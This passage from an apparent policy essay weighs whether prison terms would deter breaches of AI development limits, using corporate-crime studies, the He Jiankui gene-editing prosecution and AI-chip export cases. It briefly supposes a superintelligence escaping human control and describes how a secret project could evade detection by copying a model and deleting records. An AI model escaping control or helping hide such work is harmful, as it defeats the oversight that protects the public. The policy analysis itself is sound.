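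From interviews with 59 top and middle managers, Simpson (1992), in *Corporate-Crime Deterrence and Corporate-Control Policies*, found that managers facing an ethical choice at work generally didn't consider sanctions. When they did, they were thinking of offences such as embezzlement, bribery and employee theft rather than crimes committed for the company's benefit. If AI researchers are similar, someone who is deterred from stealing a colleague's laptop by fear of arrest might still help to break a compute limit without thinking of it as something people go to prison for.

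Later evidence from scenarios gives more support to punishment as a deterrent. In *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) presented managers with hypothetical environmental offences and found that credible legal sanctions and the prospect of discovery by people close to the manager were the most effective influences. A manager's family can learn of an offence without a court case, but a public arrest is one way they might find out.

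Moral disapproval can depend on enforcement. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that the law deters partly by expressing social condemnation, and that it can do this only if governments reliably detect and sanction most offenders. People who see an offence go unpunished may conclude that society doesn't really object to it. By this reasoning, a life sentence that no one receives might not even create the stigma that lawmakers wanted.

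### Do executives have more to lose?

Lawmakers often assume that prison frightens executives more than it frightens ordinary criminals. An executive has a high income and a reputation to lose, while a street robber may have neither. Braithwaite and Geis argued in 1982 that deterrence should work better on corporate crimes because they are calculated risks and almost never crimes of passion. Their article opens with the day in 1961 when senior executives, including vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse, went to prison for price-fixing.

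Nine years later, Braithwaite's own research on nursing homes gave the idea little support. *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime*, an essay responding to the 2016 meta-analysis, repeats the argument that executives should be especially sensitive to punishment, but concludes that corporate behaviour responds less to legal threats than the classic theory predicts.

*Specific Deterrence in a Sample of Offenders Convicted of White-Collar Crimes* (Weisburd, Waring and Chayet, 1995) is the most direct test of how prison affects such offenders. The researchers followed 742 people convicted in seven American federal districts in the late 1970s, mostly for fraud, but also for bribery, embezzlement and antitrust offences. They estimated each offender's chance of a prison sentence from details such as prior record, remorse and the amount of harm, then compared people who went to prison with people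 who had a similar chance but did not.

Over ten and a half years, prison did not reduce the likelihood of another arrest. In an earlier draft of the paper, Weisburd and colleagues give the following figures for offenders with a new entry on their criminal record, which was usually an arrest:

| Estimated chance of prison | Went to prison | Did not go to prison |
|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 40%) | 31% | 27% |
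| Moderate (40–60%) | 41% | 28% |
| High (over 60%) | 40% | 37% |

In every row, the people who went to prison did slightly or considerably worse, although the main statistical tests could not rule out chance. One possible reason is that a conviction closes off lawful careers. A stock trader barred from the securities industry may look for illegal ways to make money, and the fear of losing a reputation no longer deters someone who has already lost it.

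The offenders were also less elite than the term "white-collar" suggests. Most were middle-class, and about a third had owned or managed a business. Fewer than half of the prison sentences were longer than six months, and federal prisoners at that time seldom served more than a third of their term. Weisburd and colleagues so could not test the effect of long sentences, and they thought a long stay in prison might reasonably influence a calculating offender. They also could not test general deterrence, because everyone in the study had already committed a crime.

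They suspected that much of the punishment came before prison. One judge they quote thought that white-collar defendants found the indictment much more traumatic than the sentence. If so, having more to lose makes people more afraid of being caught, but not necessarily more afraid of a longer sentence.

Suppose an executive considers the loss of wealth and standing from a conviction as bad as 15 years in prison, and the judge adds a three-year sentence. With a 5% chance of conviction, the expected sanction is equivalent to 0.9 years in prison. Doubling the sentence raises that to 1.05 years, while doubling the chance of conviction raises it to 1.8.

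A longer sentence can also add less when the offender is older, as many offenders in senior positions are. *Is Deterrence Relevant?* (2015), a law review article on sentencing white-collar criminals, discusses Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud cost thousands of people billions of dollars. In 2009 a judge sentenced him to the maximum of 150 years. He was 71, so 30 years would have had almost the same practical effect.

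White-collar prisoners may also cope better than people expect. In *Revisiting the Special Sensitivity Hypothesis*, Stadler, Benson and Cullen (2013) surveyed men in an American federal prison and found that white-collar inmates had no more trouble adjusting than the others, and in some respects had less, including fewer worries about their safety. But a developer deciding whether to break the law has usually never been to prison, and the threat can deter someone who wrongly expects it to be unbearable. Mastrobuoni and Rivers similarly found that abler bank robbers dreaded prison more. The survey therefore casts more doubt on whether prison frightens former inmates out of offending again than on whether the threat of it deters people who have never been there.

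Overconfidence is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, examined 49 companies that had faced enforcement action over their accounts. In about a quarter of the cases, the misstatement met the legal standard for intent from the start. In the rest, the first misstatement reflected optimism and was not necessarily deliberate. When the expected profits did not arrive, the executives were more likely to need to lie to cover the gap.

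These executives may never have faced a single clear choice between obeying the law and breaking it. Similarly, a manager at an AI laboratory might sincerely predict that the next model will stay below a limit on hacking ability, then spend a year's budget before test results show that it has not. Admitting the problem at that point would be expensive and might lead to an investigation. The threat of prison would have had little effect on the original prediction, and could encourage the manager to hide the results.

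People also persuade themselves that their conduct isn't really criminal. Benson (1985), in *Denying the Guilty Mind*, interviewed 30 convicted white-collar offenders. Those who had broken antitrust law tended to describe their conduct as normal, long-established practice in their industry. An AI developer could just as easily say that every serious laboratory automates its research or that politicians do not understand the technology. Someone who believes such an excuse may know the penalty and still not think it applies to their own work.

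The claim that elites are unusually sensitive to the threat of prison remains unproven. They have more to lose, but they also tend to have better lawyers, more confidence and more respectable explanations for what they are doing. Their sensitivity probably also varies over time. An executive risks a great deal by breaking the law while the company is thriving, but may lose the money and status anyway if it is about to fail.

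### From ordinary corporate crime to a single determined developer

The offences in these studies mostly happen often and do limited damage. A nursing home, for example, can fail a standard, receive a warning and do better the next year. No researcher has a sample of people like a rogue developer, who might commit a single offence after months of planning, believing that the future of humanity depends on it.

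Raising the chance of detection would probably deter violations of AI limits more than lengthening sentences would. Research on street crime shows this pattern, the nursing-home research shows it more weakly, and the losses that come with arrest do not depend on the offence. But detection deters people only if they expect it. The nursing-home executives expected it because inspectors visited regularly, and a hidden AI project would have no such visits.

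The insider-trading results also apply to AI development, with one difference. If developers start to believe in a law only when they see someone convicted, a government cannot wait until someone builds a superintelligence to bring its first case. It would have to prosecute smaller violations early, such as breaking the pause at 10^25 operations or lying to inspectors. These cases would have to be serious enough to attract attention and clear enough to win.

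Combining inspections, education and penalties should also help with companies that operate openly. An honest laboratory that has misunderstood a limit needs an explanation more than a threat of punishment, and a careless one needs someone to inspect its records. A secret group would receive neither inspections nor education.

Paternoster and Simpson's findings on morality are harder to apply to AI developers. Punishment mattered most to respondents with weak objections to the offence, so it might deter a developer who sees nothing wrong with breaking the limit. But the respondents had only profits, promotions and similar advantages to gain. A developer who feels a duty to finish the project would also have a moral reason to break the limit, unlike a manager who merely doesn't mind fixing prices. The risks and rewards hardly mattered to respondents with strong moral objections to the offence.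 If the same is true of people who feel morally obliged to offend, the threat of punishment might do little to deter such a developer.

The average effects estimated in these studies are also a poor guide to how the one developer who refuses to comply would respond to a threat. The head of a rogue project is probably more confident, more committed and more desperate than a typical manager.

The evidence applies much better to the people a rogue founder would need, such as a finance director, a company lawyer or a well-paid engineer, because they resemble the managers in the scenarios and the cartel survey far more than a fanatic does. Even among them, the research gives reason to expect only some to refuse or resign.

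## What followed the punishment of He Jiankui

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui is a closer match than price-fixers or nursing-home managers for an AI developer determined to take a step that almost everyone else in the field has agreed not to take. In 2018 he produced the first gene-edited babies, and a court sent him to prison for it. As of late 2026, no further births of this kind were publicly known. Supporters of criminal limits on AI could cite this record, but it helps their case only if fear of prison deterred other scientists.

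### The experiment

In November 2018, He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He used CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to target CCR5, a gene whose protein lets HIV into human cells. An edit to an embryo can reach every cell of the resulting child, including eggs or sperm, so later generations may inherit it. Biologists call this heritable genome editing. Doctors can lawfully edit some cells of a living patient, but the patient's children do not inherit that change.

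He Jiankui's team forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Two women became pregnant and gave birth to three babies. The bioethicists Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu write in The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists* that he paid each couple 280,000 yuan, about $40,000, to keep the trial confidential.

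China already prohibited what He Jiankui did, but its rules carried light penalties or none. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) explains that technical standards under a 2001 health ministry rule forbade genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction, and that ethics guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting research embryos. The guidelines carried no penalties, and a medical institution that broke the 2001 rule faced a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, roughly a ninth of what one couple received for keeping quiet.

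A month before the announcement, He Jiankui told the Associated Press that he believed such births were legal because no Chinese law specifically forbade them (Medical Xpress, 2019). The forged certificate shows that he expected objections, but he was also giving interviews to prepare for publication, which he is unlikely to have done if he expected arrest. His case is weak evidence that the threat of prison fails to deter, because nobody had clearly made that threat in 2018.

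Several people outside the team knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. William Hurlbut, an American bioethicist, wrote after the trial that he had warned him it could end this way, according to the Associated Press' *China convicts 3 researchers involved in gene-edited babies*. Stanford University reviewed the contacts that Hurlbut and two colleagues had with He Jiankui and found no misconduct. The Associated Press had earlier obtained emails in which He Jiankui told the Nobel laureate Craig Mello about a pregnancy, seven months before the announcement. Mello replied that he disapproved and did not want to hear more. No public record suggests that any of these people alerted the Chinese authorities, and it was not obvious whom they should have told. A project that many people know about is easier to discover only if one of them has a reason to report it and somewhere to take the report.

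### Why prosecutors charged unlicensed medicine

On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two collaborators, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, of illegal medical practice. All three pleaded guilty. He Jiankui received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Zhang received two years and a fine of 1 million yuan, and Qin received an 18-month sentence with a two-year reprieve and a fine of 500,000 yuan, according to Moritsugu, in *Chinese scientist linked to gene-edited babies sentenced to prison*.

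Prosecutors charged the three defendants under article 336 of the criminal code, which punishes people who practise medicine without a licence. None of them had one, and a court could treat a clinical trial as a medical activity. Lei and Qiu explain that the defendants' other conduct broke only administrative rules and ethical norms, which was not a crime. They thought it "ridiculous" to reduce the affair to unlicensed medicine, though they praised the court for listing the ethical violations. Article 336 capped the sentence at three years unless prosecutors could prove serious harm to a patient's health, so He Jiankui received the longest term available.

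Prosecutors were lucky that the defendants were not doctors. Yuting Zhu and Jonathan Moreno point out in The Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid* that convicting a licensed doctor of malpractice would have required showing that a patient died or suffered grave harm. Damage from an edited gene might not appear for years, so a qualified fertility specialist could perhaps have done the same experiment and avoided prison. Prosecutors who had only ordinary criminal law to use against a rogue AI developer would need similar luck, because a developer who bought chips lawfully and stole nothing might not have broken it.

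The regulators' sanctions will last much longer than the prison terms. The health commission banned the three offenders for life from working in assisted reproduction, and the science ministry barred them from receiving public research money. According to Zhu and Moreno, the three also may not apply for permits to study human genetic resources.

Other laboratories could learn little from the trial about how such a project escapes notice. The court released no information, according to Lei and Qiu, so the public relied on the state news agency. Stratfor's *Is China Effectively Reforming Its Biotechnology Laws?* (2019) noted shortly before the verdict that China had not fully explained how He Jiankui had managed the experiment.

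### What China forbids now

China's legislature then made the act a separate crime. Since 1 March 2021, article 336-1 has forbidden anyone to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a person. The maximum sentence is seven years, as China Daily reported. A "serious" case carries up to three years and an "especially serious" one three to seven, with a fine in both.

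The amendment made the law much clearer but only somewhat harsher. If a court considered a repeat of the 2018 experiment serious but no worse, it could impose at most three years, the sentence He Jiankui received. But the new article applies with or without a medical licence, so it covers doctors, and nobody could now plausibly claim to think such births were legal. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* called the amendment a retrospective justification for jailing He Jiankui.

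Chinese scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory and grow them for up to 14 days, and the crime begins only at implantation. Implantation is a convenient boundary because it happens at a particular moment, requires a clinician, and is hard for the people involved to mistake for anything else. The main offences in the British AI draft cover much earlier work, including research objectives that might lead to superintelligence. AI development may have no equally clear last step that a law could use as the boundary.

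Ethics rules have also tightened. According to Caixin's *China Explicitly Bans Editing DNA of Human Reproductive Cells* (2024), the science ministry called any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed" in a guideline published in July 2024. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), in force since 1 May 2026, counts implanting an altered embryo as clinical research and forbids clinical research that the state prohibits or that raises significant ethical issues. Only top-ranked hospitals may run trials of new biomedical techniques. They need approval from an academic committee and an ethics committee, and must then register the trial with the national health authorities within five working days. A hospital that asks another institution to supply cells or recruit patients must tell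 it whether the trial is registered. This gives the institution a simple way to notice something wrong, which the couples and outside advisers of 2018 did not have.

Enforcement is still difficult. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, argues that evidence is hard to collect because the experiments are specialised, and that dividing oversight among several agencies can leave gaps.

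A recent case of a different kind of gene editing shows that hospitals and universities can also be slow to reveal bad news. A six-year-old girl died in 2025 after an experimental treatment for a condition that did not threaten her life. Her death was still undisclosed when McCarthy (2026) reported it in July 2026 in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*. A scientist later lost their job, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026).

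### Bans with and without prison

Most countries that have a policy on heritable editing oppose it. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined 96 countries' policies in 2020. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) report in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that 70 of these countries had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. Baylis's team counted five more that prohibited it with exceptions. Countries were much less settled about editing embryos that stay in the laboratory. Eleven allowed it, 19 prohibited it and 56 had no clear policy.

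The survey counted guidelines and treaties as well as statutes, so its figures don't show how many of the 70 countries would imprison an offender. Some might only issue a reprimand. Many of the bans also long predate He Jiankui's punishment, so the figures don't show that it caused a wave of new ones. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) notes that a European convention of 1997 already forbade heritable changes to the human genome. Britain, Canada and Australia also had criminal bans before 2018.

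| Country | Main obstacle to starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Maximum prison term for that specific act |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Criminal ban | 15 years |
| Britain | Criminal ban in the fertility law | 10 years |
| Canada | Criminal ban | 10 years |
| China | Criminal ban since 2021 | 7 years |
| United States | Regulator may not consider an application | No specific offence |

The United States restricts the editing of human embryos by withholding federal money and permits. A clause in federal spending laws, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, forbids the use of federal funds for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Privately funded laboratories can still edit embryos lawfully in many states. A clinical trial would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but since late 2015 Congress has used another spending clause to stop the agency from considering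 such applications. A company that went ahead without permission could still face charges under the general food and drug law, the same law under which John Park was convicted over rodents in his warehouse. The usual maximum sentence is one year in prison, or three if the offender intended to defraud.

A funding ban affects only people who need that particular money. The Chinese investigators said He Jiankui had raised his own.

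### A Russian scientist who asked permission

In June 2019, while Chinese authorities were still investigating He Jiankui, the Moscow geneticist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos too. *Russian geneticist answers challenges to his plan to make gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019) quotes him on international efforts to ban such work: "We can't stop progress with words on paper."

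Russian law prohibited genetic engineering in most circumstances, but it was unclear whether or how the authorities would apply the ban to an embryo, according to Scientific American's *Russian Biologist Plans More CRISPR-Edited Babies*. Rebrikov first intended to disable CCR5, as He Jiankui had done, and looked for women with HIV who wanted children. He couldn't find a suitable couple, so he switched to a gene that causes hereditary deafness, according to *Future of Genetically Modified Babies May Lie in Putin's Hands*, a September 2019 Bloomberg article republished by The Moscow Times.

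Rebrikov also said he would seek approval from three government agencies. By late September 2019 he was complaining that everyone was "just yammering" and nobody would set the rules, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Will Putin Prevent Rebrikov from Attempting Heritable Genome Editing?*. The health ministry then called the experiment "premature" and supported the World Health Organization's position against heritable editing, the center reported.

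The Chinese convictions came only after this setback and do not seem to have frightened Rebrikov. In September 2020 an international commission concluded that heritable editing was still unsafe. Rebrikov read its report and told New Scientist that he was going ahead anyway, according to Futurism's *Remember CRISPR Babies?*. By 2025 he had still not gone ahead, which Zou and colleagues attribute to the lack of Russian approval.

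Rebrikov, the scientist who most openly rejected the ban, apparently stopped because officials did not approve his plan. He worked in Moscow, so a Chinese prison sentence was never much of a threat to him. But he announced his plan and asked permission. The rogues who matter for AI limits are people who would not ask, and withholding a permit can't stop them.

### How much the absence of further births proves

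Nobody can be sure that the three Chinese children are the only gene-edited children. An edited child looks like any other, and the parents may have promised to keep quiet. Rebrikov said he was "fairly certain" that scientists were already breaking the taboo in secret, according to The Moscow Times, but he offered no evidence. The 2018 births became known largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition for them. A scientist who wants fame has to reveal the offence and will almost certainly be caught, but one who only wants to sell a service to rich clients can stay hidden.

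Even if no one has repeated He Jiankui's experiment, that could be largely due to chance. Chinese researchers published the first experiment on editing human embryos in April 2015, and He announced the birth of gene-edited babies about three and a half years later. At that rate, about two more offences would be expected in the seven years after the convictions, with about a 14% chance of none. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain. CRISPR has also become cheaper and more familiar since then, so someone who expected offences to become more frequent would find their absence harder to attribute to chance.

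### He Jiankui after prison

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022. According to BioEdge, he opened a new laboratory to work on gene therapy for rare diseases and began recruiting patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting condition. Gene therapy on a patient's own cells is lawful if the authorities approve the trial.

He Jiankui is still interested in editing embryos. In 2023 he proposed research on edits that might protect people from Alzheimer's disease, and said he would not implant any human embryo. In 2024 he told the Japanese newspaper Mainichi that he was proud of his earlier work, but that he would use discarded embryos and follow Chinese and international rules.

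Prison may have made him more careful, or he may no longer have the means to offend. His conduct fits both explanations equally well. The lifetime ban keeps him away from fertility clinics, and few hospitals would quietly lend an operating room to the best-known offender in the field. In the terms used for AI developers, the first explanation is specific deterrence by the prison sentence, and the second is incapacitation by the bans and his fame. His pride in the experiment gives some reason to favour the second.

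### Companies looking for a place to work

Several American companies have openly tried to commercialize embryo editing. Preventive, based in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman, his husband, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company says it will establish whether editing can safely prevent disease before it sells the technique. These details come from *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of a Financial Times report.

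Two competitors closed within a year. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money, and Manhattan Genomics returned its capital to investors after its founders, Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli, disagreed about where the business should operate. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough. In March 2026 Tie founded another embryo-editing company, Origin Genomics. Nucleus Genomics, which charges $9,999 to screen embryos for diseases and traits, is paying for editing research at Columbia University and hopes eventually to offer editing to its customers.

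Some of these companies expected to work around restrictive laws. Chase Denecke, Bootstrap's founder, thought the first customers might be couples who travelled to countries with lenient rules on fertility treatment. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. If a criminal ban in one country pushes the work to another, counting offences only in the first will make the ban look more successful than it is.

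The founders mostly attributed their difficulties to a lack of money. Denecke said that few venture capitalists understood the technology or how it could make a profit. Hysolli thought uncertainty about regulation might discourage investment, and Will Harborne of LongGame Ventures said that ethical concerns kept the firm from investing in the near future. None of them mentioned prison in these statements, but a legal ban may still work by deterring investors, who will not fund a product that is illegal in their main market. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a critic of the companies, told the Financial Times that the companies could not be stopped.

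None of these companies is known to have implanted an edited embryo. They work openly and talk to journalists, so they resemble an AI laboratory lobbying for a looser limit more than one secretly breaking it.

### Other reasons scientists held back

Scientists had condemned the experiment before any court did. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be wrong to proceed with clinical germline editing until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui went ahead anyway. After the births, the condemnation was directed at individual scientists. He Jiankui's university dismissed him within two months, long before a judge sentenced him. In October 2019 Cohen reported that Rebrikov had faced "widespread condemnation in Russia and elsewhere". A young embryologist watching these events could have concluded that the experiment would end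 a career, whatever the courts did.

Scientists also had technical reasons to wait. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place, and it can edit some of an embryo's cells but not others, so it is hard to tell from a small sample of cells which edits the child will have. Those problems are shrinking. In June 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) described new research on human embryos at the single-cell stage and the worries it had caused. If technical risk was the main deterrent, there should be more attempts in the next few years, even though the penalties have not changed.

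Few parents need embryo editing. A man with HIV can already have uninfected children by other methods. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so editing would mainly help the few who cannot produce a healthy embryo. Rebrikov's difficulty in finding a couple suggests that the market for his first idea was small. Demand could become much larger if companies could reliably use editing to raise intelligence, as some supporters hope. But the developmental biologist Robin Lovell-Badge told the Financial Times that attempts to enhance such traits were very unsound.

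The prospect of prison probably helped too, since it is hard to believe that a Chinese fertility doctor today would ignore a seven-year maximum sentence and a famous conviction. But the other obstacles would have kept offences rare anyway, and there are too few cases to separate the effects. Comparing countries does not help much, because there has been no known case since 2018 either in places with long sentences or in places without a specific crime.

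### How the case compares with AI

The embryo offence is far cheaper than an illegal training run. Rebrikov put the cost of editing one embryo at about a million rubles, then about $15,500, and companies have talked of an eventual $5,000. At the rental price assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about a thousand times Rebrikov's figure. The embryo offence has stayed rare despite being so cheap, which is mildly encouraging for AI limits. The higher cost of a training run no longer helps if a developer steals a finished model or makes progress with small automated experiments.

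Large AI projects are also easier to detect while they are under way. A data centre draws a lot of electricity and fills a building with chips, whereas a fertility clinic implanting an edited embryo looks the same as one implanting an ordinary embryo. After the offence, however, embryo editing leaves more lasting evidence, because a DNA test can reveal the change throughout the child's life, while an AI developer can copy a model to a disk and delete the records.

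The court in Shenzhen convicted three people, but the experiment needed many more, including parents who agreed to take part. A rogue AI project needs specialists and chips, but no volunteers from the public. Its staff may also have a stronger reason to stay. Gene-editing researchers who obeyed the ban lost little, because they could use similar skills to work on lawful therapies, as He Jiankui now does. Researchers who obey an AI limit can also find lawful work, but they may believe they are giving up a share in the most valuable technology ever made. Governments also compete to develop AI, and they have shown no comparable interest in competing to produce edited babies.

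The biggest difference between human gene editing and AI development is what could happen after a first violation. He Jiankui's 2018 experiment put three children at risk, and any inherited changes would spread only when those children had children of their own, perhaps 25 years later. China had time to arrest him, study the gap in its criminal code and close it. If a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be no time to respond.

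## What export-control prosecutions have achieved

American prosecutors have brought many criminal cases under export-control law, against engineers, professors and company executives, and since 2025 several have concerned the chips used to train large AI models. Because gene editing has led to only one criminal case, the export-control cases give a better idea of how often people deliberately break a technology law, how often the authorities catch them, and what sentences they receive.

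### What counts as an export

An export control bars people from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the State Department licenses military technology under the Arms Export Control Act. The Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act. Advanced AI chips are dual-use, and since October 2022 sellers have needed a licence to send most of the best ones to China.

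Under US law, a professor in Tennessee who shows controlled technical data to a Chinese student has exported it to China, even if the data never leaves the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Published research and most basic university research are exempt.

Section 4819 of title 50 of the US Code (published on GovInfo) makes it a crime to wilfully violate the export controls on dual-use items, to wilfully attempt or conspire to do so, or to aid and abet a violation. An individual can receive up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Sanders and Casar bill has the same maximum prison term but also covers recklessness, whereas a careless exporter commits no crime under section 4819. Careless exporters still risk losing the right to export, as well as civil penalties, which Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019) gives as $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction,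 whichever is greater.

### A professor who ignored the warnings

John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, studied plasma actuators, devices that use electrically charged gas to control the air flowing over a wing. The US Air Force wanted them for drones and hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, which passed part of the work to Roth's laboratory. Roth's graduate students included one from China and one from Iran.

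Several university administrators told Roth that foreign students should not work on the project, and one warned him not to take its data abroad. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Roth*, he took paper and electronic project reports with him when he went to China to lecture in 2006.

At Roth's 2008 trial, the judge told the jury that it could convict only if Roth had "voluntarily and intentionally violated a known legal duty". Without the administrators' warnings, Roth could have claimed that he never understood the rules. The jury convicted him of conspiracy, illegal exports and wire fraud.

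The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Roth's convictions in an opinion by Judge Martin (*USA v. John Roth, et al*, 2011). Roth argued that the data did not yet count as military technology. The court disagreed because the project's final objective was to put the actuators into military drones, according to FindLaw's *US v. Roth* (2011). Roth also argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the technology was on the official list of munitions. The court ruled that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, according to the Export Law Blog. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2011, the National Law Review reported.

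If courts read an AI law the same way, a prosecutor would have to prove that an engineer knew the training run was illegal, but not that the engineer knew which clause it broke. A written warning from a colleague or a regulator would be strong evidence that the engineer knew the run was illegal. An AI law could require a laboratory's compliance staff to give such warnings, which would deter some people and make it easier to convict those who ignored them.

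Roth was 72 when the judge sentenced him to four years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. He stayed free during his appeals and entered prison in 2012, six years after his trip to China. To someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, a four-year sentence that starts in six years is equivalent to about 1.8 undiscounted years.

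The threat of prison did not deter Roth, even though people he worked with told him he was breaking the rules. He may not have believed that anyone went to prison for this, since his was the first conviction for a deemed export, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*. His case now shows other professors that people do, and universities use it in compliance training. Nobody seems to have measured whether laboratories became more careful.

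### The AI-chip cases

The chip cases involve much larger sums. By December 2026, prosecutors had charged 14 people in five federal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The values below come from prosecutors and are allegations except where defendants pleaded guilty.

| Case | Value according to prosecutors | Individuals charged | Pleas and status |
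|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa, November 2025 | 400 older A100 chips exported; $3.89 million in payments | Four | Charges filed |
| Houston ("Operation Gatekeeper"), December 2025 | At least $160 million of chips exported or attempted | Three | One guilty plea, two not guilty |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold, $510 million of them forwarded to China | Three | One guilty plea, one not guilty, one at large |
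| Zheng, Kelly and English, March 2026 | Millions of dollars of chips sought | Three | Charges filed |
| Greg Lui, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | One | Arrested |

In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export Nvidia H100 and H200 chips using false shipping papers. CyberScoop put the number of chips at more than 7,000. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and agreed to cooperate, which could shorten his sentence, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Prosecutors also charged two businessmen, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who pleaded not guilty.

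Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips during the operation, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Nobody will train a model in China on those chips, whatever sentences the defendants receive. The seizure worked by incapacitation, which does not depend on deterring anyone.

A policy change undercut the announcement. On the same day, the US government said it would allow Nvidia to sell China a chip it had previously restricted, and many of the smuggled chips were that model, The Wire China reported. Hsu's exports were still crimes, because he had no licence. But it is hard to persuade people that an act is shameful while the government is negotiating how much of it to permit. An AI development limit that changed with trade talks would have the same problem.

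The Super Micro case reached higher up a company. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founder of the server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked for it in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. All three were charged with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States, according to CFO Dive. Prosecutors say they sold servers to a firm in Southeast Asia that passed many of them on to China.

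Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, as Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported, and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Sun's plea does not prove the charges against Liaw, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

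Prosecutors allege that the group showed decoy servers to the company's own auditors in August 2025 and to a Commerce Department officer in December. News of the arrests in Tampa and Houston shortly before the December inspection gave Sun fresh reason to fear prison, but he apparently continued the deception. Stigler's point about marginal deterrence may explain this, because Sun was already liable for the earlier shipments and confessing would have guaranteed his arrest.

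*Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Super Micro had broken export rules once before, in a case involving Iran. That case did not keep a contractor from diverting the company's servers years later.

In the most recent case, the FBI's counterintelligence chief alleges that Greg Lui, a California businessman, sold servers to the Chinese government (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Taiwan has also begun to prosecute. EconoTimes reported that prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 advanced servers had entered China.

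### Sentences well below the maximum

Few of the defendants in the chip cases have been sentenced. In one early case, a judge in Los Angeles sentenced a Chinese national in June 2026 to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). That is 5% of the statutory maximum of 20 years.

Older cases ended in harsher sentences. In 2019, a jury convicted the electrical engineer Yi-Chi Shih of conspiring to illegally export circuits with military applications and of several other offences, including mail fraud. The judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison and fined him $300,000, according to the Department of Justice. A developer who looked up the usual sentences for people like Roth and Shih would expect four or five years in prison rather than 20.

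The gap between maximum and actual sentences weakens the comparison that lawmakers like to draw with the long maximum terms in export-control law. Judges reserve the longest sentences for the worst cases, and a first offender who pleads guilty and cooperates rarely gets close to the maximum. The same would probably happen under an AI law, except perhaps for someone who had nearly finished a dangerous system.

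### When only the company pays

Prosecutors have often charged a company but none of its employees. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Over several years it had supplied a Chinese military university on the US government's blacklist, partly by using an alias for the university. Cadence agreed to pay about $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. The announcement of the plea agreement included no charges against any employee.

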